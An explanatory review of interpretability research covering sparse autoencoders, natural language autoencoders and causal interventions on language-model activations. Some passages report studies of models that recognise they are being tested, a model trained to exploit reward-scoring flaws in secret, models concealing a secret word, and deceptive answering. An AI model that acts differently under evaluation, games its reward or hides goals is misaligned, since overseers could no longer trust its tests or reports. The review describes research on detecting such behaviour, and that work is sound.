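A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds activations from a dictionary of directions, which usually holds far more directions than an activation has numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions for the activations of Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 numbers each. Researchers make the dictionary this large because they suspect that models use superposition, fitting in more features than an activation has numbers by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are active at once.

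An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

*f* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

The encoder computes one weighted sum of the activation *x* for each feature in the dictionary, and σ sets most of these sums to zero. The nonzero entries of *f* are the strengths of the active features. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to get the reconstruction *x̂*.

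In a toy SAE, each activation is a pair of numbers, and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the activation's reading along each direction, so (3.1, 3.9) gives 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. If σ sets every value below 4 to zero, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (2.99, 3.98), which is close to the original.

Training minimises

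*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*

where *S* grows with the number or the total strength of the active features. Some SAEs drop this penalty and simply keep the largest values. Penalising total strength has a side effect. Suppose a single feature could rebuild an activation perfectly at a strength of 5, and λ is 1. The loss is then (5 − *f*)² + *f*, which is smallest at *f* = 4.5, so the SAE understates the feature. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, discuss this shrinkage along with another problem, dead features, which are never active and so get no training signal. On artificial data with heavily overlapping directions, SAEs that keep only the largest values lost over 95% of their dictionary in this way.

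### What researchers measure instead of accuracy

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't mark an individual SAE feature right or wrong. Instead, they test the SAE on things it should do well if its features are right.

The most common measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x̄* is the average activation. If the average squared distance of activations from *x̄* is 100 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 15, the FVE is 0.85. Always predicting *x̄* gives an FVE of 0. FVE depends mostly on whatever varies most, so an SAE can miss a feature that accounts for 1% of the variance and still score 0.99, even if the model's answer depends on that feature.

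To catch such losses, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In the residual stream, FVE was substantial at every layer, but the reconstructions from layers 2 to 4 harmed the model's predictions much more than those from the first two layers.

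Researchers often convert this change in loss into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. If the model's normal loss is 2.5, its loss with the reconstruction is 2.6 and its loss with zeros is 12.5, the SAE has recovered 99% of the loss. Setting the whole activation to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can get a high percentage. The percentage also covers all the features together, so it gives no information about any one of them.

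Both measures need to be read alongside the average number of active features, because an activation is easier to rebuild with more of them. One SAE in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, recovered 99.5% of the loss on Gemma-2-2B but had about 1,290 active features per token, too many for anyone to read. A low number doesn't prove quality either, since researchers usually choose it. When He and colleagues allowed 160 active features instead of 80, FVE barely changed, but the model's predictions generally degraded less.

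Another test measures how well the best single feature classifies a known concept, such as positive sentiment. Researchers pick the feature whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, fit a probe to that feature's strength alone, and report the probe's accuracy. This test needs labeled examples, so it covers only concepts researchers already have in mind. A low score may also mean the SAE has split the concept across several features.

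Finally, researchers can check whether separate training runs find the same features. Ghosh and colleagues paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, they compared runs on less data with a run on 500 million tokens. They found that 2% of features were shared when the smaller run used 5 million tokens, and 29% when it used 50 million. Yet reconstruction was already close to that of the full run. Features paired below the threshold can have little in common. For example, one pair matched a feature for the word "average" with a feature for mathematical formatting.

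Even these percentages may be too high for independent runs. In two of the three published example pairs, the features have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. Agreement between runs does not prove that a feature is right, because two SAEs can make the same mistake, such as merging two features that usually occur together.

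### Tests with planted features

Researchers can know the correct features in advance by making artificial activations from features they chose. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives 16,384 features nearly random directions in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation by adding up the directions of about 34 active features, each scaled by its own strength. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" would.

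They then trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million of these activations. They treated each learned feature as a classifier for the planted feature whose direction was most similar to its own. They computed its precision, recall and F1, as one would for a probe, and averaged each score over all the learned features.

No SAE came close to a perfect score. The best type, the Matryoshka SAE, which must also rebuild activations from just the first part of its dictionary, reached an F1 of about 0.88 despite a poor FVE. The type with the best FVE, which picks features one at a time to account for what the earlier picks left out, had a poor F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, this type's FVE rose while its F1 fell, which means it rebuilt activations better by using the wrong features.

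An F1 of 0.88 also leaves out the planted features that no learned feature matched. An SAE with 4,096 features can match at most a quarter of the 16,384 planted ones. Korznikov and colleagues instead measured the share of planted features that SAEs recovered. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs dictionaries of the same size. The table shows the results.

| Planted features | FVE | TopK SAE | Three other types |
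|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | about 0.67 for the three other types | 99.9% | almost none |
| Some much more common than others | 0.71 | 43% | 7–9% |

In the first setting, one of the three weaker types found 3 of the 3,200 features. In the second, which is more realistic, almost all the features the SAEs found were the most common ones. All four types had about the same FVE there, so FVE could not have shown which type had, at its best, recovered six times as many features as the others. These directions overlap more than those in SynthSAEBench, so the test is harsher.

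In both tests, every planted feature is a straight direction, which favours SAEs. Features with more complicated shapes therefore cannot explain poor results. A good result would be harder to interpret, since nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they overlap.

### Scoring a feature's verbal label

People usually see an SAE feature as a short label, such as "words expressing kindness". To test a label, researchers check whether it predicts where the feature is active. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model reads up to 15 texts that activate the feature most strongly and writes the label. A second copy then gets only the label and 100 new texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and predicts which texts activate it. The label's score is the share of correct predictions.

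Suppose a feature is active only on South American currencies, but its label is "money". The judge correctly marks all 50 active texts as active. Only 4 of the 50 random inactive texts mention money, so it gets the other 46 right too, and the label scores 96%. If the inactive texts had all been about European currencies, the judge would have marked every one as active, and the label would have scored 50%. Random texts make an overly broad label look accurate, so a stricter test would include inactive texts on closely related subjects.

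As with probes, a test set in which half the examples are positive doesn't show how many false alarms a label would cause in ordinary text, where most features are rarely active.

Label scores can also rise while reconstruction gets worse. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on random data with training on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Training on the varied activations gave higher label scores in 79% of comparisons but preserved the model's predictions less well.

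### Comparisons with random features and with probes

If these scores measure what an SAE has learned, an SAE that could not learn properly should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real activations with three restricted SAEs. In the first, the decoder's directions were fixed at random values, and in the second, the encoder's weights were. In the third, training could change the decoder's directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

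The handicapped SAEs scored close to the normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on single-feature classification, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts by changing features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

But most of these near-matches come from the third version, which is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 lets training turn a direction by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are almost at right angles, that is enough to bring a direction to a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. The two fully frozen versions were much worse at reconstruction, with FVEs of 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.79 for the third version and 0.85 for a normal SAE.

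The single-feature classification result is harder to dismiss, because one type of SAE scored 0.70 with completely random decoder directions, the same as when fully trained. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any given concept by chance, so this score especially should be compared with a random baseline.

Another check trains a normal SAE on an untrained language model. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, whose title reports that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers". An untrained model's activations still carry information about the tokens in the text, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. A good label for such a feature is weak evidence of what the language model learned.

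Ordinary probes provide a high benchmark for SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs did worse than logistic regression probes on real models. Their own tests on SynthSAEBench, where the correct answers are known, gave the same result. Probes trained on the 4,096 most common planted features had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The information was therefore in the activations, but the SAEs failed to isolate it. However, the probes were trained with labels, and each used a cut-off chosen to maximise its F1, while an SAE feature counted as active at any strength above zero. A probe is the better choice if labels exist for the feature of interest, but an SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

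### Natural language autoencoders

Reading an SAE means interpreting its features one by one. Anthropic's researchers tried to avoid this step by using ordinary text in place of the list of active features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of the studied model together:

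1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces an activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

When training started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on another model's summaries of the source texts. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

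The descriptions also became more useful. On tasks such as identifying the topic of a text, a reader who saw only the description of an activation from Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83% of the time before the main training and 86% after it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tasks. These figures therefore track progress in training but do not show that the activation provided any information beyond what was in the text.

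The training doesn't require descriptions to be true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Lima" whenever the studied model reads about Quito, and "Quito" whenever it reads about Lima. The reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap, and the FVE will be as high as if both names were right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise describes reconstructions that depend on the wording of a false claim.

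Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. So most of the information is in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording. But this check would not catch the swapped cities, since "Lima" means the same city in French.

FVE can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. If the reconstructor guesses "right" without any description, its squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the error is then 0 or 4, which still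 averages 2.

### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract from each description the claims that could be checked against the text. A substantial share of these claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat as FVE rose.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Another language model, used as a judge, classified between 76% and 93% of the autoencoders' claims as unsupported or contradicted by the source text. For example, one text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says the text is about someone's real name, but gives the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and later as "Tracy Ellzell".

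These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, because the judge counts every claim the text does not support, and some of those claims may be about what the model expects to come next. A reader using the same descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The different judges and models may also explain why one study found a flat rate and the other a rising one.

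Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found three patterns that help separate true claims from false ones. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details. For example, a description of a text on Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text did not mention. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to settle individual cases. In practice, the researchers read descriptions for recurring themes and check specific claims by other means.

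Lek and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing the reward. Their reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the verbalizer is rewarded for descriptions that help remove the noise. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" now helps because it rules out directions that the noisy copy leaves open. On Gemma-3-12B, most claims were still unsupported or contradicted by the text, but the share was 61% with this method, compared with 78% with the standard one, and the descriptions were about equally useful.

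### Describing states that nobody can observe

Researchers can easily catch a false claim about the text because they have the text. The most interesting descriptions are about the model itself, such as one indicating that the model suspects it is being tested, but researchers have no independent record of what the model suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken such a suspicion, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

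For each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, they described the activations at 50 random tokens. They counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They then made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In real coding sessions, the rate was 2 in 50, and both cases were conversations about designing evaluations.
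- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a vector derived from prompts telling the model that it was being tested. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered it.
- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

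Together these results are better evidence than any single description, but each has another possible explanation. Evaluations differ from real use in format as well as purpose, a confound Devbunova also found in probes for test awareness, and rewriting a prompt changes its format too. If researchers add a vector for "this is a test", a verbalizer may mention tests because that vector is in its input, whether or not adding it changed what the model believes.

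The rates are not probabilities that the model believes it is being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare conditions. A response counts as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions qualifies, so false alarms add up, as they did with extra attempts in Patchscopes. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware by mistake. The rule can also miss cases. In one evaluation of whether the model will resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

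Researchers can approximate labels by training a model to have a particular hidden state. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* used models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's revealed the word in most cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about flaws in the system that scores AI responses, and had then learned to exploit those flaws in secret. AI agents investigating this model could use a natural language autoencoder to discover that it had learned about the flaws, even without access to its training data. SAEs did not reliably help. But the verbalizer, the part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions, had started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained traces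 of the invented documents. Some of what it wrote about the flaws may have come from those traces instead of the activations.

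## How to test whether the model uses an extracted feature

Probes, verbalizers and autoencoders read activations without changing them, so they cannot show that a model's answer depends on a feature. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature while the model runs and measure the effect on the output.

### Three ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention removes a direction from an activation, which is also called ablation. Barez and colleagues give the formula for a probe with weights *w*:

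*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Here *h* · *w* is the activation's reading along the probe's direction. In the toy model with the two Quito sentences, the Peru activation was (0.7, −1.0, 0.5), the truth direction was (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the reading was −0.5. The formula changes the activation to (0.7, −0.6, 0.8), whose reading is zero, and the model continues from this new activation. If the model then does worse at a task, something along that direction helped with it.

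Zero is not always a neutral value. The two Quito sentences have an average reading of 0.85, so zero is closer to the false sentence's reading than to the true one's. Researchers can set the reading to its average instead. Finding no change is also ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in a second place or reach the answer by another route.

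Patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another run:

1. Run the model on a source text and save the activation at one layer and token.
2. Run it on a target text that differs in the feature.
3. At the same layer, replace the target's activation, or its reading along one direction, with the source's.
4. Let the model finish and check whether its output has moved towards the output for the source text.

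For a direction *v* of length 1, step 3 is

*h*′ = *h*_target + (*v* · *h*_source − *v* · *h*_target) *v*

Patching from the Ecuador sentence into the Peru sentence raises the reading from −0.5 to 2.2 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. If the model then treats "Quito is in Peru" as true, changing this one value was enough to change its answer. Removing the feature instead tests whether the model needs it.

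Steering adds a vector at a strength α that the researcher chooses:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

With α = 2.7, this has the same effect on the Peru sentence as the patch. With α = 20, the reading becomes 19.5, which may be far beyond anything the model produces by itself. A change in output shows that the direction can influence the model, but adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output. Researchers should therefore try several strengths and compare each result with the effect of a random vector of the same length.

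Steering is more convincing when its effect is specific. Belinkov describes an early example from Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural. They shifted a language model's activations to make the probe more accurate. The model's general word prediction hardly changed, but it did better on tests of subject-verb agreement.

### Properties that a task does not require

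Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their task gives them no reason to learn. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. To make tense useless for this task, the researchers kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained comparison networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, and then trained probes for tense on past-tense and present-tense sentences.

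They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table gives probe accuracy averaged over four kinds of network, where chance is 50%. "Constant" means the property had the same value throughout training.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, varied | Pretrained word vectors, constant | Vectors learned from scratch, varied | Vectors learned from scratch, constant |
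|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 81.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| Number of the subject | 79.0% | 78.2% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| Number of the object | 74.8% | 73.8% | 64.0% | 63.5% |

Making a property useless for the task barely changed how well a probe could read it. Much of the probe's accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, but it still scored above chance on networks that learned their vectors from scratch.

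The controls were imperfect because the automatic parser used to sort the sentences matched the probing dataset's tense labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which networks received two strings of letters and had to output whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, always after the first letter, so that it could not help with the task. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on networks with shorter activation vectors, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information they don't need.

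These experiments show that a probe can score highly on a feature that is useless for the task. Ravichander and colleagues did not change any activations in these comparisons, so they did not directly test whether the networks responded to the feature.

### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses extracted features. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did clearly better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word from its last layer. In the main experiment BERT could see the word, so its accuracy before the removal was about 94%.

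Removing many directions does damage whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
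| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a decodable feature can be unused. A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points from the normal 57.7%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. A feature that is unused in one layer or task may therefore be used in another.

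They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (about 0.09 in magnitude, *p* = 0.87). This is weak evidence because it covers only six properties, and the result depends on how one measures the probe's success. The probe for names has the highest accuracy in the table but is only 7 points better than always guessing the most common label. If one ranks the properties by this gain instead, the same figures give a correlation of 0.77. Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models relied more on properties that were easier to extract. Probe results can thus be a rough guide to which properties a model uses, though they sometimes mislead, as with phrase boundaries.

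The tests are more reliable evidence that accuracy drops than of how much it drops. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 directions from activations that contain only 768 numbers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six tests with the original procedure and two newer ones. One of these, LEACE, removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. For grammatical relations, it removed only 41 directions. The table shows BERT's word accuracy after each removal.

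| Property | Original procedure | Equally many random directions | LEACE | Equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With the original procedure, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the drops from targeted removal are not evidence that BERT uses those two. With LEACE, targeted removal lowered accuracy more for all three. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them with LEACE lowered accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

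Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the correct labels back and retrained the part of the network that predicts the word. After LEACE, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties. After the original procedure, accuracy for grammatical relations recovered only to 87%, which suggests that the procedure had removed other useful information too.

The result also depends on which layer is tested. *LEACE* (2023) reports that removing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time had a mild effect on word prediction until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Probes for parts of speech do best in earlier layers, so a researcher who picked the layer with the highest probe accuracy would have tested one where removing the feature had little effect on word prediction.

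### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements on six subjects, in plain and negated form, and told it to answer deceptively. At layer 20, just before the model's answer, a truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

To break the probe into SAE features, they ranked all 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. For a feature with direction *d*ᵢ and strength *f*ᵢ, the two scores were

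weight in the probe = |*w* · *d*ᵢ|

influence on the output = average of |∂*M* / ∂*f*ᵢ|

*M* is the model's score for the answer "True" minus its score for "False", so the second quantity estimates how much *M* would change if the feature became slightly stronger. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the probe did pick out some influential features, but most of the features it weighted heavily were not among the most influential.

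To test these rankings, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted groups of features from the activation while the model ran:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

With 16 features in each group, this gave the flip rates mentioned earlier: 13% for features that ranked high on both lists, 6% for those that ranked high only for the probe, and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two rates were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%, and the rate for random features was 1.0%.

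They also compared the shared features with other groups of the same size and with the whole probe direction. These figures are averages over five runs of 600 statements each.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entire probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features chosen by probe weight and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
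| 16 features with the largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the most estimated influence | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The probe direction as a whole clearly affects the answers, but the features with the largest probe weights are not necessarily the ones the model relies on. A feature can have a large weight but rarely be active, and removing it then does nothing. The most successful group of 16 features was chosen partly by how strongly they activate, and removing it flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction.

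The comparison with random features is weaker evidence than it seems, because most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so removing 16 random ones hardly changes the activation. The features with the largest probe weights are a better comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, yet it flipped half as many answers. The size of the change therefore cannot explain why removing the shared features flipped more answers.

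Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still worked. After every removal, it still answered only "True" or "False", though this test is lenient because a model choosing between those two words at random would pass. The model also remained confident in its answers, and the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens changed only slightly. Removing more shared features sometimes flipped fewer answers. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

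The method depends on the SAE preserving the signal the probe detects. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating in code, the reconstructed activations kept only 26% of that signal. Removing SAE features changed the probe's output on the reconstructions but hardly affected its output on the real activations. They did not treat this result as evidence about what the model used. Other researchers should also check how much of the probe's signal the reconstructions keep before they interpret the effect of removing features.

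### Changing all of the feature and little else

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) proposes two scores for an intervention. Completeness measures how fully it changes the target feature, and selectivity measures how little it changes other features. This differs from a probe's selectivity, which compares the probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones.

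To compute both scores, they trained separate validation probes on data that they did not use to design the intervention. For a feature with two values, such as singular and plural, the formulas reduce to:

- completeness of a swap = the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value
- completeness of a removal = 1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the probability of either value after the removal
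- selectivity = 1 − |*q*_after − *q*_before| / max(*q*_before, 1 − *q*_before), where *q* is the probability of one value of another feature

If a validation probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after a removal, completeness is 0.2. If the intervention changes the probability for an unrelated feature from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (*C*) and selectivity (*S*), 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*), which is low if either score is low. An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness for a swap.

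Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular, even though "keys" is plural. The target was the number of the subject, and the other feature was the number of the noun just before the blank. These are the results for three methods in the last layer:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
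|---|---|---|---|
| Linear swap (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Non-linear swap (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear removal (the procedure from *Amnesic Probing*) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The linear swap and the linear removal used the same probes, so the difference in their results came from how they used them. The linear swap also had the largest effect on behaviour, reducing BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb from 98.6% to almost zero at most strengths. No method was the most reliable in every layer, and non-linear swaps did better than linear ones in layers 1 to 9. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper's own method reached perfect completeness on that model and was more reliable than three earlier methods on nearly all the tests.

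Canby and colleagues suggest that removal gives poor results because it may create activations that no sentence could produce. Swapping singular for plural corresponds to a real change in the text, from "boy" to "boys", but English has no noun without grammatical number. Neither BERT nor the validation probe may therefore have learned to process an activation without number. This also makes removal scores hard to interpret, since a low score may mean that the feature is still there, or that the validation probe makes confident predictions about activations unlike any in its training data.

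An intervention should leave the model in a state that it could normally reach. Copying an entire activation from a real run comes closest, although the copied activation may not fit with the others around it. Researchers can check whether the changed activation has a normal length and whether its readings are within the range that real texts produce. A swap can fail this check even if it is complete and selective.

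### Effects that the intervention creates

In Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a network with only three internal numbers shows how a patch can create the effect it seems to find. For an input *x*, the internal numbers and the output are

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

In normal runs, only *h*₃ carries the input to the output, because the output ignores *h*₁ and *h*₂ is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, replacing the value along it with the value from a run on 5. This changes (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output, 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

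Patching this direction has the same effect as patching *h*₃ because the patch moves part of the difference between the two runs from *h*₁, which cannot affect the output, into *h*₂, which can. This makes the direction look as if it carried the input, even though no input would ever set *h*₂ to 2, as the patch does.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model does this using information about which name came first. The researchers trained a direction in one MLP so that patching it would switch this information. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, where 100% means no preference and anything higher means a preference for the wrong name.

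| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The entire activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The part of that direction that can reach the output | 14% | 128% |

When Makelov and colleagues copied the whole MLP activation, the order of the names did not switch at all, but copying one trained direction removed almost half the preference. Most of this effect disappeared when they left out the part of the direction that does not change the MLP's output. In the residual stream, copying either the whole activation or the direction worked, and leaving out the equivalent part made little difference. They conclude that the residual stream carries the order of the names and that the MLP result is an illusion.

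Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, mainly object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the three-number network, *h*₃ is supposed to be the correct direction. But after removing the part of this direction that has no effect on the output, patching 5 into a run on 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by the same test *h*₃ would be an illusion too. Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's actual choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They think effects of this kind reveal real facts about how a network could compute.

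Makelov and colleagues partly anticipated both points. They acknowledge that the roles of the three directions in their toy network depend on the choice of axes, and they argue that a 47% shift matters because several components usually contribute to an answer. The reply does show that looking for an ignored part of a direction is a poor test by itself. It is a weaker objection to the first row of the table, because if copying everything in the MLP does not switch the order, the effect of a direction within it is weak evidence that the model normally uses the MLP to pass the order on.

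Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular directions separately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. The sum is exact for the three-number network because that network is linear. Patching *h*₃ raises the output by 4, and so does patching the halfway direction. Patching everything also raises it by only 4, so patching the one remaining direction must lower it by 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

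When researchers train a direction to change the output as much as possible, patching that direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. In a small model that read film reviews, patching one trained direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared in fourteen models. The excess came largely from the training, so a study of a trained direction should also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. The model may still use a direction with a larger effect than the whole activation, but the larger effect is not extra evidence that it does.

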